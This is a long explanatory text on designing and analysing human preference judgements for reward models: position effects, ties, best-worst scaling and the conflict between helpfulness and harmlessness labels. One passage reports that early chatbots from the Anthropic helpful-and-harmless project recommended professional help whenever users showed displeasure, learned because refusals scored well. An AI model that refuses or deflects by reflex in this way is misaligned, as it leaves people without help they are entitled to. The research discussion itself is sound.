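The order term, δ, is the extra utility a response gets from coming first. If *x* comes second, the formula subtracts δ instead of adding it. The table shows how often the better response wins when δ is 0.4, a value chosen for illustration.

| True utility gap | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
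|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 52% | 62% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 72% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 95% | 2.93 |

With a gap of 0.5, a developer who always showed the better response first would estimate the gap at 0.9, and one who always showed it second would estimate 0.1. Showing it equally often in each position would give an estimate of 0.48, so counterbalancing removes nearly all the bias. Counterbalancing works less well when order has a larger effect. If δ were 2, the better response would win 92% of the time in first position and 18% in second, and the average of 55% would imply a gap of only 0.21.

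Fitting the order term along with the utilities avoids this shrinkage. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a free statistics package, lists an order effect among the standard options. A developer who recorded which response came first could also fit δ as one extra parameter when training a reward model.

Neither remedy removes the noise. Many preference datasets have one judgement per pair, so each pair appears in only one order even if the dataset as a whole is balanced. With a gap of 0.5, when the better response comes second, the label picks it only slightly more than half the time. Two annotators who see such a pair in opposite orders agree 51% of the time, compared with 53% if order had no effect.

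The model also assumes that δ is the same for every annotator. If half the annotators favored the response on the left and the other half favored the one on the right by the same amount, the fitted order term would be zero, but position would still affect their answers.

### People reading model-written answers

There is little human data on how order affects judgments of chatbot responses. The most relevant test is in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025). In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer from documents that a search engine has found. The researchers collected six answers of about 250 words to each of 65 queries, three by people and three by GPT-4o. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs on seven questions, such as which was easier to follow and which was better overall.

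Gienapp and colleagues had five workers judge each of the 975 pairs, and collected five more judgements for each of 377 pairs with the answers in reverse order. If position swayed the workers, those who saw a pair in the same order should agree with each other more than with those who saw it reversed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. Averaged over the seven questions, alpha was 0.18 for one order, 0.20 for the other and 0.18 when the two were pooled. They concluded that the judgements were robust to order.

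This is a weak test, because a substantial order effect barely changes alpha when agreement is so low. Suppose every pair had a utility gap of 0.93 and δ was 0.4, so that workers chose the first answer 58% of the time. Alpha would be about 0.18 within each order and 0.17 for both together, a difference too small to notice in the real results. If δ were 0.8, workers would choose the first answer 66% of the time, and alpha would be 0.16 within each order and 0.13 for both together, a difference the researchers would have been more likely to detect. Their results are therefore evidence against a large order effect but not a moderate one.

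Counting how often workers chose the first answer in the 377 reversed pairs would be more informative. Each answer comes first in one order and second in the other, so only position or chance could cause an uneven split. Gienapp and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could do this count.

The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment picked the first response 54% of the time, excluding cases where they chose neither. This is weak evidence that they favored the first position, because the first responses may have been slightly better. Only showing the same pairs in both orders could distinguish the two explanations.

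### Position in a best-worst set

The evidence on best-worst questions is more direct, though it comes from a survey about trust. In *Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys*, Campbell and Erdem (2015) asked 616 people in the UK whom they trusted for information about nanotechnology in food. Each person saw eight lists of five institutions and picked the ones they trusted most and least in each list. The lists drew on a pool of 16 institutions, including government departments, supermarkets and newspapers.

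The researchers had prepared 300 versions of the survey, in which every institution appeared about 150 times in each of the five positions. Without an order effect, each position would therefore get about 20% of the picks. The 4,928 answers came out like this:

| Position in the list | Share of "most trusted" picks | Share of "least trusted" picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 18.9% |
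| 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 (bottom) | 18.0% | 21.1% |

Both columns differ from an even split by more than chance would explain, but the effect is clearly stronger for "most trusted". Campbell and Erdem fitted a maxdiff model with a constant for each position. For "most trusted" picks, the constant for the top position was 0.31 higher than the one for the bottom, about the same as the difference in trust between the Department of Health and food industry scientists. The difference between the most trusted institution, the Food Standards Agency, and the least trusted, newspapers, was 2.59. Position could therefore change the order of institutions with similar levels of trust but would rarely put newspapers ahead of the Food Standards Agency.

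People picked the top institution as least trusted slightly more than 20% of the time. If being at the top worked like extra utility, they would have done so less than 20% of the time. The top of the list may attract attention whichever question people are answering, so a single order term like δ would not describe the effect well. The effect also complicates any test of whether "best" and "worst" choices use the same scale, because position could make them look different even if people's opinions were consistent.

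These averages combine people who differ widely in how much position affects them. Campbell and Erdem used a latent class model, which sorts respondents into groups by the pattern of their answers. In the version that fitted best, position influenced about half the respondents to some extent, and 22% chose by position alone. One group, 6% of the sample, would pick the institution in the top position as most trusted 40% of the time, whatever it was, and the one in the bottom position only 4% of the time.

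The 22% estimate probably includes people who weren't paying attention to position either. Most of them belong to a group that spread its "most trusted" picks fairly evenly, from 24% for the top position to 16% for the bottom. People clicking at random would give similar answers, and the model had no separate class for them.

Campbell and Erdem recommend rotating the items but warn that this is unlikely to solve the problem. A market research paper, *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984), also argues that rotation doesn't eliminate position bias. Rotation gives every item the same advantage, but people who choose by position still add votes that have nothing to do with the items.

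In the antidepressant example, annotators who follow Luce's formula pick response B as the best of four 64% of the time and D 3% of the time. If a fifth of annotators instead choose by position alone, and the developer rotates the responses, B's share falls to 57% and D's rises to 8%. No response gains an unfair lead, but the gap between B and D estimated from these picks shrinks from 3 to 2.

It isn't clear how well these results would carry over to chatbot responses. The name of an institution takes a second to read, but an annotator judging four long responses might forget the first before finishing the last, which could help or hurt the first response's chances. Stacking four responses in a column might also produce a different bias from placing two side by side, since Campbell and Erdem cite research on shop shelves in which vertical position had a stronger effect than horizontal position.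 They also suggest that shorter lists might reduce position effects, which would favour sets of three or four over larger ones.

### Asking for the best or the worst first

Campbell and Erdem's survey always put "trust most" before "trust least", so it can't show whether the order of the two questions matters. The fixed order is also another possible explanation for why position affected "most trusted" picks more strongly. If people usually answered that question first, they may have been scanning the list from the top, and by the second question they already knew what was on it.

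Even an annotator with stable utilities can answer slightly differently depending on which question comes first. In the earlier sequential-model example, the difference was less than one percentage point. That would hardly matter in training, but it means researchers shouldn't take every difference between the two question orders as a change in opinion.

The first question could have a larger effect if it changes how people read. Someone looking for the best answer about antidepressants might focus on useful detail, while someone looking for the worst might focus on danger. They could then apply the same standard to the second pick. To test this, a developer could ask half the annotators for the best response first and the other half for the worst first, then compare how often each best-worst combination occurs. Letting annotators choose the order wouldn't test this, because people who start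 with the worst response may differ from those who start with the best.

### Drift over a session

Gienapp and colleagues also looked for signs of learning or fatigue. Each questionnaire had 15 pairs in random order and took 25 minutes on average. Agreement was almost the same for the first seven pairs (an alpha of 0.19) as for the rest (0.20). This is mildly reassuring for short sessions, but professional annotators may work for weeks. Stable agreement also doesn't rule out a shift in standards, since workers could all gradually become stricter and still agree at the same rate.

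Fatigue can make position effects worse. Suppose a tired annotator reads less carefully, so that a utility gap of 0.5 has half its usual influence, while the order term stays at 0.4. The better response then wins 66% of the time when it comes first but only 46% when it comes second. Some of Popp and colleagues' participants began skimming during a long series of pairs, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

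Best-worst questions might tire annotators less because each one collects more information, so a session needs fewer of them. Health economists adopted a related format partly to ask fewer questions, since too many choice tasks can push people into shortcuts. But four responses take longer to read than two, and no study has directly compared the two formats on chatbot responses, so it is hard to say which would tire annotators sooner.

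Shuffling the prompts separately for each annotator stops drift from affecting one kind of prompt more than another. If every prompt about medicines came at the end of the session, a developer could not tell whether annotators were less consistent about medicines or were tired. One comparison can also influence the next. After reading advice to stop an antidepressant at once, an annotator might judge the next cautious answer more favourably.

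The thesis *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews tournament schedules that balance these carryover effects as well as home and away games. Such schedules suit a fixed pool of items, but random order is more practical with tens of thousands of prompts and one judgement per pair.

### When indifference looks like an order effect

In the earlier table, order mattered most for the closest pairs. Showing a response first instead of second raised its share of wins by 20 percentage points when the two responses were equally good, but by only 4 points when the gap was 3. Since close pairs are common in preference data, even a modest order effect can change many labels.

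Forced choices can also create an order effect among people whose opinions don't depend on position. Suppose 30 out of 100 annotators see no difference between response A (the tapering plan) and response C (the refusal). They have to choose one, so they choose the one on the left. The other 70 split evenly between A and C. Whichever response is on the left then wins 65 times out of 100, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives an order term of 0.62.

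Clear pairs can help distinguish this habit from a real shift in how good the responses seem. Hardly anyone is indifferent between B and D, so if only indifferent annotators click left, B should beat D about equally often in either position. If the order term of 0.62 instead applied to everyone, B would win 97% of the time in first position and 92% in second. A developer could check by collecting judgements in both orders for some clear pairs and some close ones.

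Language models show a similar pattern when they have to choose, though this is not evidence about people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and let them answer only "A" or "B". When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. In close cases GPT-4o tended towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

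Mazeika and colleagues interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the answers from both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices. This improvement doesn't prove that the models were indifferent, because averaging would also cancel an ordinary bias towards one letter.

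Elections offer the closest human parallel. Johnson and Miles, in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, cite earlier findings that a candidate's place on the ballot influences voters who know little about the candidates. One explanation is that people think of more arguments for the candidates whose names they read first. If annotators do the same with responses, position would change their opinions as well as decide between responses they consider equal, so allowing ties would only partly solve the problem.

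### What a tie option gains and loses

Gienapp and colleagues offered a neutral answer on six of their seven questions. For about 20% of pairs, the five workers still reached no majority on most of the questions. Three members of the research team judged 30 of these pairs and couldn't agree either, with an alpha of 0.03. The experts chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Workers may therefore avoid a tie button unless the instructions make clear that using it is acceptable.

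Workers could give a neutral answer when asked which response better answered the query, but not when asked about overall quality. If forcing a choice had made workers click based on position much more often, agreement should have dropped more on overall quality when the researchers combined the two orders. It dropped by the same amount on both questions, from 0.16 and 0.17 to 0.15 on overall quality and from 0.18 and 0.19 to 0.17 on answering the query. However, the test is as insensitive here as it was for order effects in general.

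To use ties in training, a developer needs a model that gives them a probability. Glickman describes one that Davidson published in 1970, in which the three possible outcomes have these relative weights:

*x* wins : *y* wins : tie = exp(*u*(*x*)) : exp(*u*(*y*)) : ν exp((*u*(*x*) + *u*(*y*))/2)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. With ν at 1 and a gap of 0.5, the better response wins 42% of the time, the worse one wins 25%, and 33% of answers are ties. The ratio of wins to losses is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, so discarding the ties would leave the estimated gap at 0.5.

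Another common model treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes a version in which the annotator forms a noisy impression of the difference between two items and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) covers models for scales on which people can also say how strong their preference is.

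Under the threshold model, discarding ties exaggerates the gap between two responses, because the remaining answers come disproportionately from occasions when the difference seemed large. If a third of answers are ties when two responses are equally good, a developer who drops the ties will estimate a true gap of 0.5 as 0.66. Many developers discard ties, so their reward models may exaggerate small differences in quality if annotators behave as the threshold model assumes.

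Whether a tie option yields more information than a forced choice depends on how people answer when they can't declare a tie. In Davidson's model with a gap of 0.5 and ν = 1, each answer gives 0.16 units of Fisher information about the gap. A forced choice gives 0.24 units if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, so offering ties loses about a third of the information. But if the people who would have declared a tie click at random instead, a forced choice gives only 0.11 units, and the tie option is about 50% more informative.

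Real annotators probably fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues found that annotators often had a consistent preference between two responses with the same rating, and a tie button would let them skip these slight preferences. A tired annotator could also use it to avoid a difficult comparison. Asking annotators to choose a response and then say whether their preference is strong, slight or negligible would keep the weak preferences and still identify the doubtful ones, but it would require an extra click.

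Best-worst questions could also allow ties. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model to sets of more than two items, so an annotator could say that B and C are equally good and D is the worst. An annotator who found all four responses alike would still need a separate option to say so.

A developer can also detect ties without asking for them by collecting each comparison in both orders. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) did this in *EigenBench*, with language models as judges. If a judge switched to the other response when the order was reversed, they recorded both answers as ties. They then fitted Davidson's model.

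Judging each pair in both orders is easy with language models but harder with people. An annotator who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer, and using two annotators doubles the reading. Two people also disagree for reasons unrelated to order. With a utility gap of 0.5 and no order effect, they would choose different responses 47% of the time, and the same rule would record those pairs as ties.

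## Do "best" and "worst" choices use the same scale?

A best-worst answer is more informative than a pairwise one partly because its two picks can be combined. If an annotator picks B as best and D as worst, both picks are evidence about the same ordering, provided the annotator used the same standard for both. If they used two standards, combining the picks would give a score that describes neither judgement. Researchers mostly assume a single standard without testing it. Of the 119 best-worst studies in agricultural and environmental economics reviewed in *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?*, 114 did so.

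### Fitting one scale, then two

The usual test fits several models to the same answers, each less restrictive than the last. Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, used these three:

- **One scale, equal noise.** This is the single-utility assumption, with "worst" utilities that simply reverse the "best" ones.
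- **One scale, different noise.** The "worst" utilities are the reversed "best" utilities, all multiplied by the same number. A multiplier below 1 means that people answer the "worst" question less consistently.
- **Two scales.** Each question has its own utilities, which the data can place in any order.

Each model includes the one before it as a special case, so a less restrictive model never fits worse. Researchers have to check whether it fits better than chance would explain. They compare the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the answers people gave. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is true, this statistic should be about equal to the number of extra parameters.

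With tens of thousands of answers, even a trivial difference passes this test, so researchers often add the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter more heavily as the data grow. A more practical check is to test whether two scales predict answers left out of the fitting better than one scale does.

### Noise can look like a second scale

Suppose our annotator has one scale, with the same utilities as before, but finds "worst" questions tiring and answers them half as consistently. Asked separately for the worst of all four responses, they now pick D 46% of the time instead of 64%, and B 10% of the time instead of 3%. A developer who fits the "worst" answers alone will get utilities of −1 for B, −0.5 for C, 0 for A and 0.5 for D, whereas reversing the original utilities would give −2, −1, 0 and 1. The two sets differ for every response except A, even though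 the annotator's opinions haven't changed.

Davis, Burton and Kragt note that choice models confound utilities with random error, so only the ratios between utility gaps can separate the two. In the example, every gap shrinks by half, so a multiplier of 0.5 explains the whole change. If the annotator instead judged "worst" by danger alone, they might be even less likely to pick the refusal, C, as worst than to pick B. No positive multiplier can swap the order of B and C, so that would be evidence of a second scale.

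Economists usually work with ratios by calculating willingness to pay. In Giergiczny and colleagues' study of students' holiday choices, staying in a hotel instead of on a campsite added 0.52 to a holiday's utility, and each extra 1,000 zlotys on the price subtracted 2.19. Dividing 0.52 by 2.19 gives about 0.237, so the hotel stops being worth it once it adds about 237 zlotys to the price. If the students had answered more carelessly, both utility numbers would have shrunk by the same proportion and the 237 would have stayed the same.

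Disagreement between annotators can also make "best" and "worst" choices seem to use different scales. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses C, B, A, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Response C, the refusal, then gets half the "best" picks and half the "worst" picks. No single set of utilities for the whole group can explain this, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* presents a method for distinguishing this kind of disagreement from real inconsistency, and its case study suggests that real inconsistency may affect only some respondents.

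The position effects that Campbell and Erdem found and the mismatch in Luce's formula that de Palma and Kilani analysed can also make "best" and "worst" choices appear to use different scales when they use the same one.

### Evidence for one scale

*The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (Hawkins, Marley and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments. People judged the areas of shapes in one and chose between mobile phones in the other. Some questions asked only for the best option, some only for the worst, and some for both.

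In both experiments, asking people for the worst option didn't change which option they picked as best, and asking for the best didn't change which they picked as worst. People seldom picked as worst the options they often picked as best, and vice versa. This pattern held both within individuals and between them.

Hawkins and colleagues also modelled how long people took to choose. They used a linear ballistic accumulator, in which each option has a running total that rises at a steady speed. The first total to reach a threshold determines the choice, and the time it takes determines the response time. If "best" and "worst" choices use the same scale, an option whose total rises quickly when people look for the best should rise slowly when they look for the worst. Versions of the model with this inverse relationship fit the data well. This is a harder test than predicting choices alone, because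 a model could predict the right choices and still get the timing of easy and difficult ones wrong.

The experiment on areas is less informative here because size is a single physical quantity, and people presumably use it to find both the largest and the smallest shape. Choosing between phones is closer to judging AI responses, since people have to weigh several features. But a poor camera only makes a phone less good, and doesn't create the kind of conflict raters face when an answer about antidepressants is both detailed and dangerous.

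### Evidence against

In the same year, Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby concluded the opposite in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, finding that "best" and "worst" answers do not come from the same process. In their account, people evaluate the options in two steps and are more likely to pick the worst option first. Choices made later in the sequence had systematically larger coefficients, and so did choices of the worst option. They interpret the second result to mean people are surer about what they like least than what they like most.

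Less noise makes all the coefficients larger. These findings are therefore strong grounds for rejecting the model with equal noise, but on their own they are compatible with best and worst choices sharing one scale, with a different multiplier for each. The task also differed from an annotator's, which is to compare whole responses. Giergiczny and colleagues describe it as picking the best and worst features of a single option, as the dermatology patients did in Flynn and colleagues' study.

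The most detailed evidence here comes from Giergiczny and colleagues' own tests, which used whole options. In their largest dataset, 822 students at the University of Warsaw chose between holidays described by features such as price, length, accommodation and nightlife. Each student completed nine sessions over a month, and each session had 16 sets of four holidays. In a third of the sets, students picked the best holiday, then the worst, then the better of the remaining two. In another third, they picked the best, then the second best, then the third best. In the rest, they could pick in any order they liked.

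The two fixed formats gave nearly the same rankings. Based on how often each holiday took each place, the formats matched in 93.8% of cases for first place and 93.9% for last. The complete order matched in 86.4%. Each student saw a given set in only one format, so these figures measure agreement between groups of students and don't show how stable any one student's choices were. Still, asking for the worst holiday doesn't seem to have made students think about holidays differently.

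The utilities were less stable. The table gives likelihood-ratio statistics for the holiday data and for two surveys of British commuters, who picked the best and worst of three options. One survey asked 916 rail passengers about train services, and the other asked 391 rail and bus passengers about routes.

| Data | Choices compared | Gain from allowing different noise | Further gain from allowing separate utilities | Model with the best BIC |
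|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | Best, then worst | 0.0 | 492 | Two scales |
| Holidays | Best, then second best | 272 | 440 | Two scales |
| Train services | Best and worst together | 4 | 215 | Two scales |
| Commuting routes | Best and worst together | 19 | 26 | One scale, different noise |

If one scale were enough, the fourth column would exceed about 30 for the holidays, or about 10 for the commuting routes, only one time in 20. All four comparisons exceed these thresholds and so reject a single scale, although BIC favors a single scale for the commuting routes. In the top row, the multiplier for the "worst" choices was almost exactly 1, which means the noise was nearly the same for both questions. A difference in noise therefore can't explain why separate utilities fitted better there.

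The second row suggests that the word "worst" did not cause the change either. Respondents in that format never had to name a worst holiday, yet utilities changed almost as much between their best and second-best choices. Giergiczny and colleagues conclude that choosing a favourite differs from choosing among lower-ranked options, however the question is worded. If so, full rankings have the same weakness as best-worst questions, and a developer can't avoid it by switching between them.

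Part of the change may come from the formula. Because both formats gave complete rankings, the researchers could reanalyse each one as if students had used the other. When analysed as best-worst choices, the best-worst data gave multipliers of 1.02 for the second pick and 0.56 for the third. When analysed as a series of "best" picks, the same data gave 0.84 and 0.83. Analysing the other format's rankings in the same two ways gave almost identical pairs of numbers. The low noise in "worst" choices appeared even in rankings collected without a "worst" question, although an earlier team had taken it as a sign that people find that question easy.

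When the students could choose in any order, they picked the best holiday first about 90% of the time. This doesn't settle which option they identified first. Dyachenko and colleagues would reply that people may spot the worst option before they click on the best.

### How much would a second scale matter?

The holiday test involved about 76,000 choices of a best or worst option, enough to detect very small effects. The model gave the students' choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 39.7% with one scale and 39.9% with two. For train services, the average probability of the complete best-worst answer rose from 25.0% to 25.3%. These gains were measured on the data used to fit the models, so they would probably be smaller for new answers.

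This makes the conflict with Hawkins and colleagues milder than it first appears. The holidays people often pick as best can also be the ones they seldom pick as worst, as Hawkins and colleagues found with phones, even if the exact utilities differ a little between best and worst choices. One scale was a good approximation for predicting the average choice.

"Best" and "worst" choices often gave different estimates of what mattered to people. Half of the 16 willingness-to-pay estimates for holidays differed significantly between the two, typically by more than a third. In the train survey, the estimates for Wi-Fi and ticket type changed sign, though some were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the route survey, average delay counted for more in "best" choices, while crowding and the frequency of delays counted for more in "worst" choices. Giergiczny and colleagues suggest that people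 may focus on the features of a bad journey when looking for the worst option, but their surveys weren't designed to test this.

Errors in a reward model's weights can matter more than errors in its average accuracy. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so a feature with too much weight will become more common even if it decided few of the annotators' choices. When all the picks in the holiday data were pooled into one scale with different noise levels, four of the 16 estimates differed significantly from those based on first choices alone. Three of the four were too low, by 20% on average.

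A more recent comparison, *Two for the price of one* (2022), also found differences between formats. It randomly assigned people to choose the best and worst options, choose the best and second best, or rank all the options. First choices differed from second choices, and preferences differed between the formats by more than noise could explain. This is harder to reconcile with the results from the Warsaw students, whose rankings hardly depended on the format.

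### Choosing and rejecting

The psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed a reason why "best" and "worst" choices might not use the same scale. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), he argued that people look for reasons to choose when asked to choose and for reasons to reject when asked to reject. An option with strong good and bad features gives people plenty of both, so they might choose it more often than a bland alternative and also reject it more often.

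His best-known example is a custody dispute. Parent A is average in every respect. Parent B has a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% of one group chose Parent B. When asked who should be denied custody, 55% of another group chose Parent B. If both groups used the same scale with equal noise, the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%.

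Noise could explain even this result. If people favour Parent B but answer the second question almost at random, about half of them will deny B custody. Shafir had about 85 people per question, and in a group that size, chance could easily produce 55% when the true rate is 50%. The custody result alone therefore can't show that people preferred B on one question and A on the other. His argument rested on a pattern across eight similar problems.

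That pattern has not replicated well. The replication project *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) gave the custody problem to more than 7,000 people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people. Two problems produced effects like Shafir's, two produced the reverse and four produced none, and the average effect was about zero.

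Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that differences between options count for more when people choose than when they reject. This resembles one scale with a smaller multiplier for rejecting, which could produce combined rates above or below 100%. Suppose the option with strong features is better overall by 0.6, and the multiplier for rejecting is 0.5. People then choose it 65% of the time and reject it 43% of the time, a total of 107%. If it is worse by 0.6, they choose it 35% of the time and reject it 57% of the time, a total of 93%.

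Response A, the plan for tapering off an antidepressant without a doctor, is the kind of option Shafir had in mind, since it is both detailed and dangerous. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose annotators see only A, B and C. When they look for the best response, they care mostly about usefulness, and the utilities are 2.5 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. When they look for the worst, they care mostly about danger, and the utilities behind that choice are 1 for A, −1.5 for B and 0 for C. The two questions then give these results:

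| Response | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Picked as worst if "best" utilities were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tapering plan) | 37% | 69% | 7% |
| B (explains risks, sends to doctor) | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| C (refusal) | 3% | 25% | 88% |

By "best" picks alone, A is far better than C. When "worst" picks are subtracted from "best" picks, A scores −32 points and C scores −22, so A ranks below C. Neither order is wrong, but the combined score would hide the fact that annotators were answering two different questions. The failed replications are a reason not to assume that every useful but dangerous response will often be picked as both best and worst. The pattern could still appear when annotators are told to put safety first in picking the worst response, since Shafir's participants had no such instructions.

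### Checking before pooling

A developer can find out with a pilot study before committing to one reward model for both kinds of pick:

1. Give some annotators only the "best" question, some only the "worst" question and some both, as Hawkins and colleagues did. Rotate the positions of the responses, and vary which question comes first for those who answer both.
2. Fit the "best" and "worst" answers separately, then fit the models with one scale. Allow different noise before concluding that the utilities differ.
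3. Compare the models on prompts left out of the fitting, and look at the kinds of response on which they disagree. A small average difference could be concentrated in answers about medicine.
4. Simulate answers from the fitted one-scale model and run the same test on them. Any difference that appears in the simulated answers comes from the formulas and not from the annotators.

This procedure needs one change for chatbot responses, because most of them appear in only one question, so their individual utilities can't be estimated reliably. The developer could instead train a network with two output layers, one on the "best" picks and the other on the "worst" picks, and then compare the two layers' score gaps between responses to each new prompt. If plotting one layer's gaps against the other's gives points close to a straight line that slopes downwards through zero, one scale is probably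 enough, and the steepness of the line reflects the difference in noise. Limited data will cause some scatter, and training two layers on separate halves of the "best" picks would show how much to expect.

If the scales differ, the simplest fix is to discard the "worst" picks, but then the format no longer collects more information per response read than pairwise comparison does. Keeping separate "best" and "worst" scores preserves that information, but the developer then has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Repeating the test for individual annotators who have answered enough questions is also useful, because if only a few of them use two scales, the developer can model those few separately and pool everyone else's answers.

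## Helpfulness and harmfulness in preference datasets

Annotators answer "best" and "worst" questions by judging responses on one quality. Developers also collect judgements about two qualities, helpfulness and harmfulness, and often train a single reward model on both. This is safest if the more harmful response is always the less helpful one.

Refusals are the obvious problem because they can be both the least helpful and the least harmful response. Suppose our annotator ranks the four antidepressant responses from most to least helpful as B, A, D, C. B explains the risks and recommends a doctor, A offers a usable plan, D gives bad advice but at least answers the question, and C refuses. The same annotator ranks them from least to most harmful as C, B, A, D. Someone who thinks that leaving a patient without advice is itself harmful would rank C differently on harm, so the annotators' instructions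 matter.

If a single score captured both helpfulness and harmlessness, the more helpful response in every pair would also be the less harmful one. That holds for B and A, B and D, and A and D, but fails for all three pairs that include the refusal. A reward model that ranked the responses perfectly by helpfulness would therefore pick the less harmful response in half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. With a second refusal in the set, it would do worse than chance.

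### Different questions about different prompts

Several of the experiments described earlier used an Anthropic dataset that has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from their pick. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and chose the *more harmful* response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

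The red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two responses, but *Constitutional AI* (2022), which uses the same data, describes them as labelling the response that was "more helpful or harmless". The difference doesn't matter for training, because picking the more harmful response marks the other as less harmful. However, the wording of the task may affect how many mistakes people make. In early versions, workers had to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke a harmful one. Bai and colleagues noticed that some workers found this confusing and that it often led to errors.

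The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data to see how the two interact. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other.

A model trained on helpfulness scored below chance on harmlessness, which suggests that the more helpful response is often also the more harmful one. This makes sense for red-teaming prompts, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most dangerous.

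The test is imperfect because the two datasets contain different prompts and nobody judged the same pair for both helpfulness and harmfulness. Training a model only on ordinary requests also gives it few examples of requests that an assistant should refuse. However, unfamiliar prompts alone would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

Reward models trained on both kinds of data did much better, especially the larger ones. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for their largest (52 billion). They suggest that a reward model may in effect learn to recognise the kind of prompt and score the responses accordingly.

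A single score per response could then work reasonably well even though the two qualities conflict. Scores only have to be comparable between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can score helpful responses higher when the prompt asks for a recipe and cautious responses higher when it asks for a weapon. This depends on the prompt showing which quality matters. The antidepressant question doesn't show this, because it is an ordinary request for help that can also get a dangerous answer.

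Earlier in the project, many of the chatbots trained with these reward models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the harmlessness data. A simple refusal was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and it was easy to learn. Because workers always picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from it, the data showed models what to avoid but little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The researchers recommended that others have workers choose the better response instead.

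A best-worst question could let an annotator who has read a set of responses identify both the one to avoid and the one to imitate. But the confusion among the early workers suggests that people who are busy provoking bad answers may not be the right people to pick the best one, so a developer could show the finished conversations to different annotators.

### Two questions about the same pair

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of different prompts by having annotators judge the same pairs of responses on both helpfulness and safety. Language models wrote most of the 44,600 prompts, and most of the prompts are requests for something harmful. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, then chose the more helpful response and, separately, the safer one. They also gave single preferences that weighed both qualities. The dataset contains 166,800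 preferences in total.

Some pairs in the published examples fit a single scale because one response is both more helpful and less harmful, but others don't. When a user asked how to bribe an official, one response explained how and the other said bribery is illegal and suggested a lawyer. Annotators judged the second response both more helpful and less harmful. When a user asked how to break into a government database, both responses offered methods. Annotators marked both as unsafe, but judged one more helpful and the other less harmful.

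The guidelines told annotators to expect such conflicts and to judge helpfulness by accuracy, the amount of relevant information and how well the response followed instructions. According to the guidelines, a correct and complete answer to a question about making a bomb meets all three criteria perfectly and becomes less safe as it improves. On helpfulness, annotators should also prefer a refusal that explains the danger to "Sorry, I can't help you", because it is more informative. Under these rules, one extra sentence recommending a doctor might improve our response C a lot.

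The share of pairs on which the two labels conflict would most directly show whether harmfulness is the reverse of helpfulness. The paper doesn't report this share, but the dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate it. The result would mainly apply to harmful requests. It would also reflect the researchers' choice to make the paired responses dissimilar by generating ten candidates for the second response and keeping those least like the first.

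It is also unclear whether two separate questions are easier to answer than one overall question. Crowdworkers agreed with the quality control team 85.1% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time, but Ji and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two types of label. Annotators could also see GPT-4's suggested safety labels and its reasons for them, which may have raised agreement because people who follow the same suggestion agree more often than people who judge independently.

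The training results support using separate labels. The researchers fine-tuned three small chatbots based on Meta's Llama models and compared each with its earlier version. The table gives the win rates averaged across the three chatbots.

| Training data | Labels | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group | Separate | 76.8% | 74.9% |
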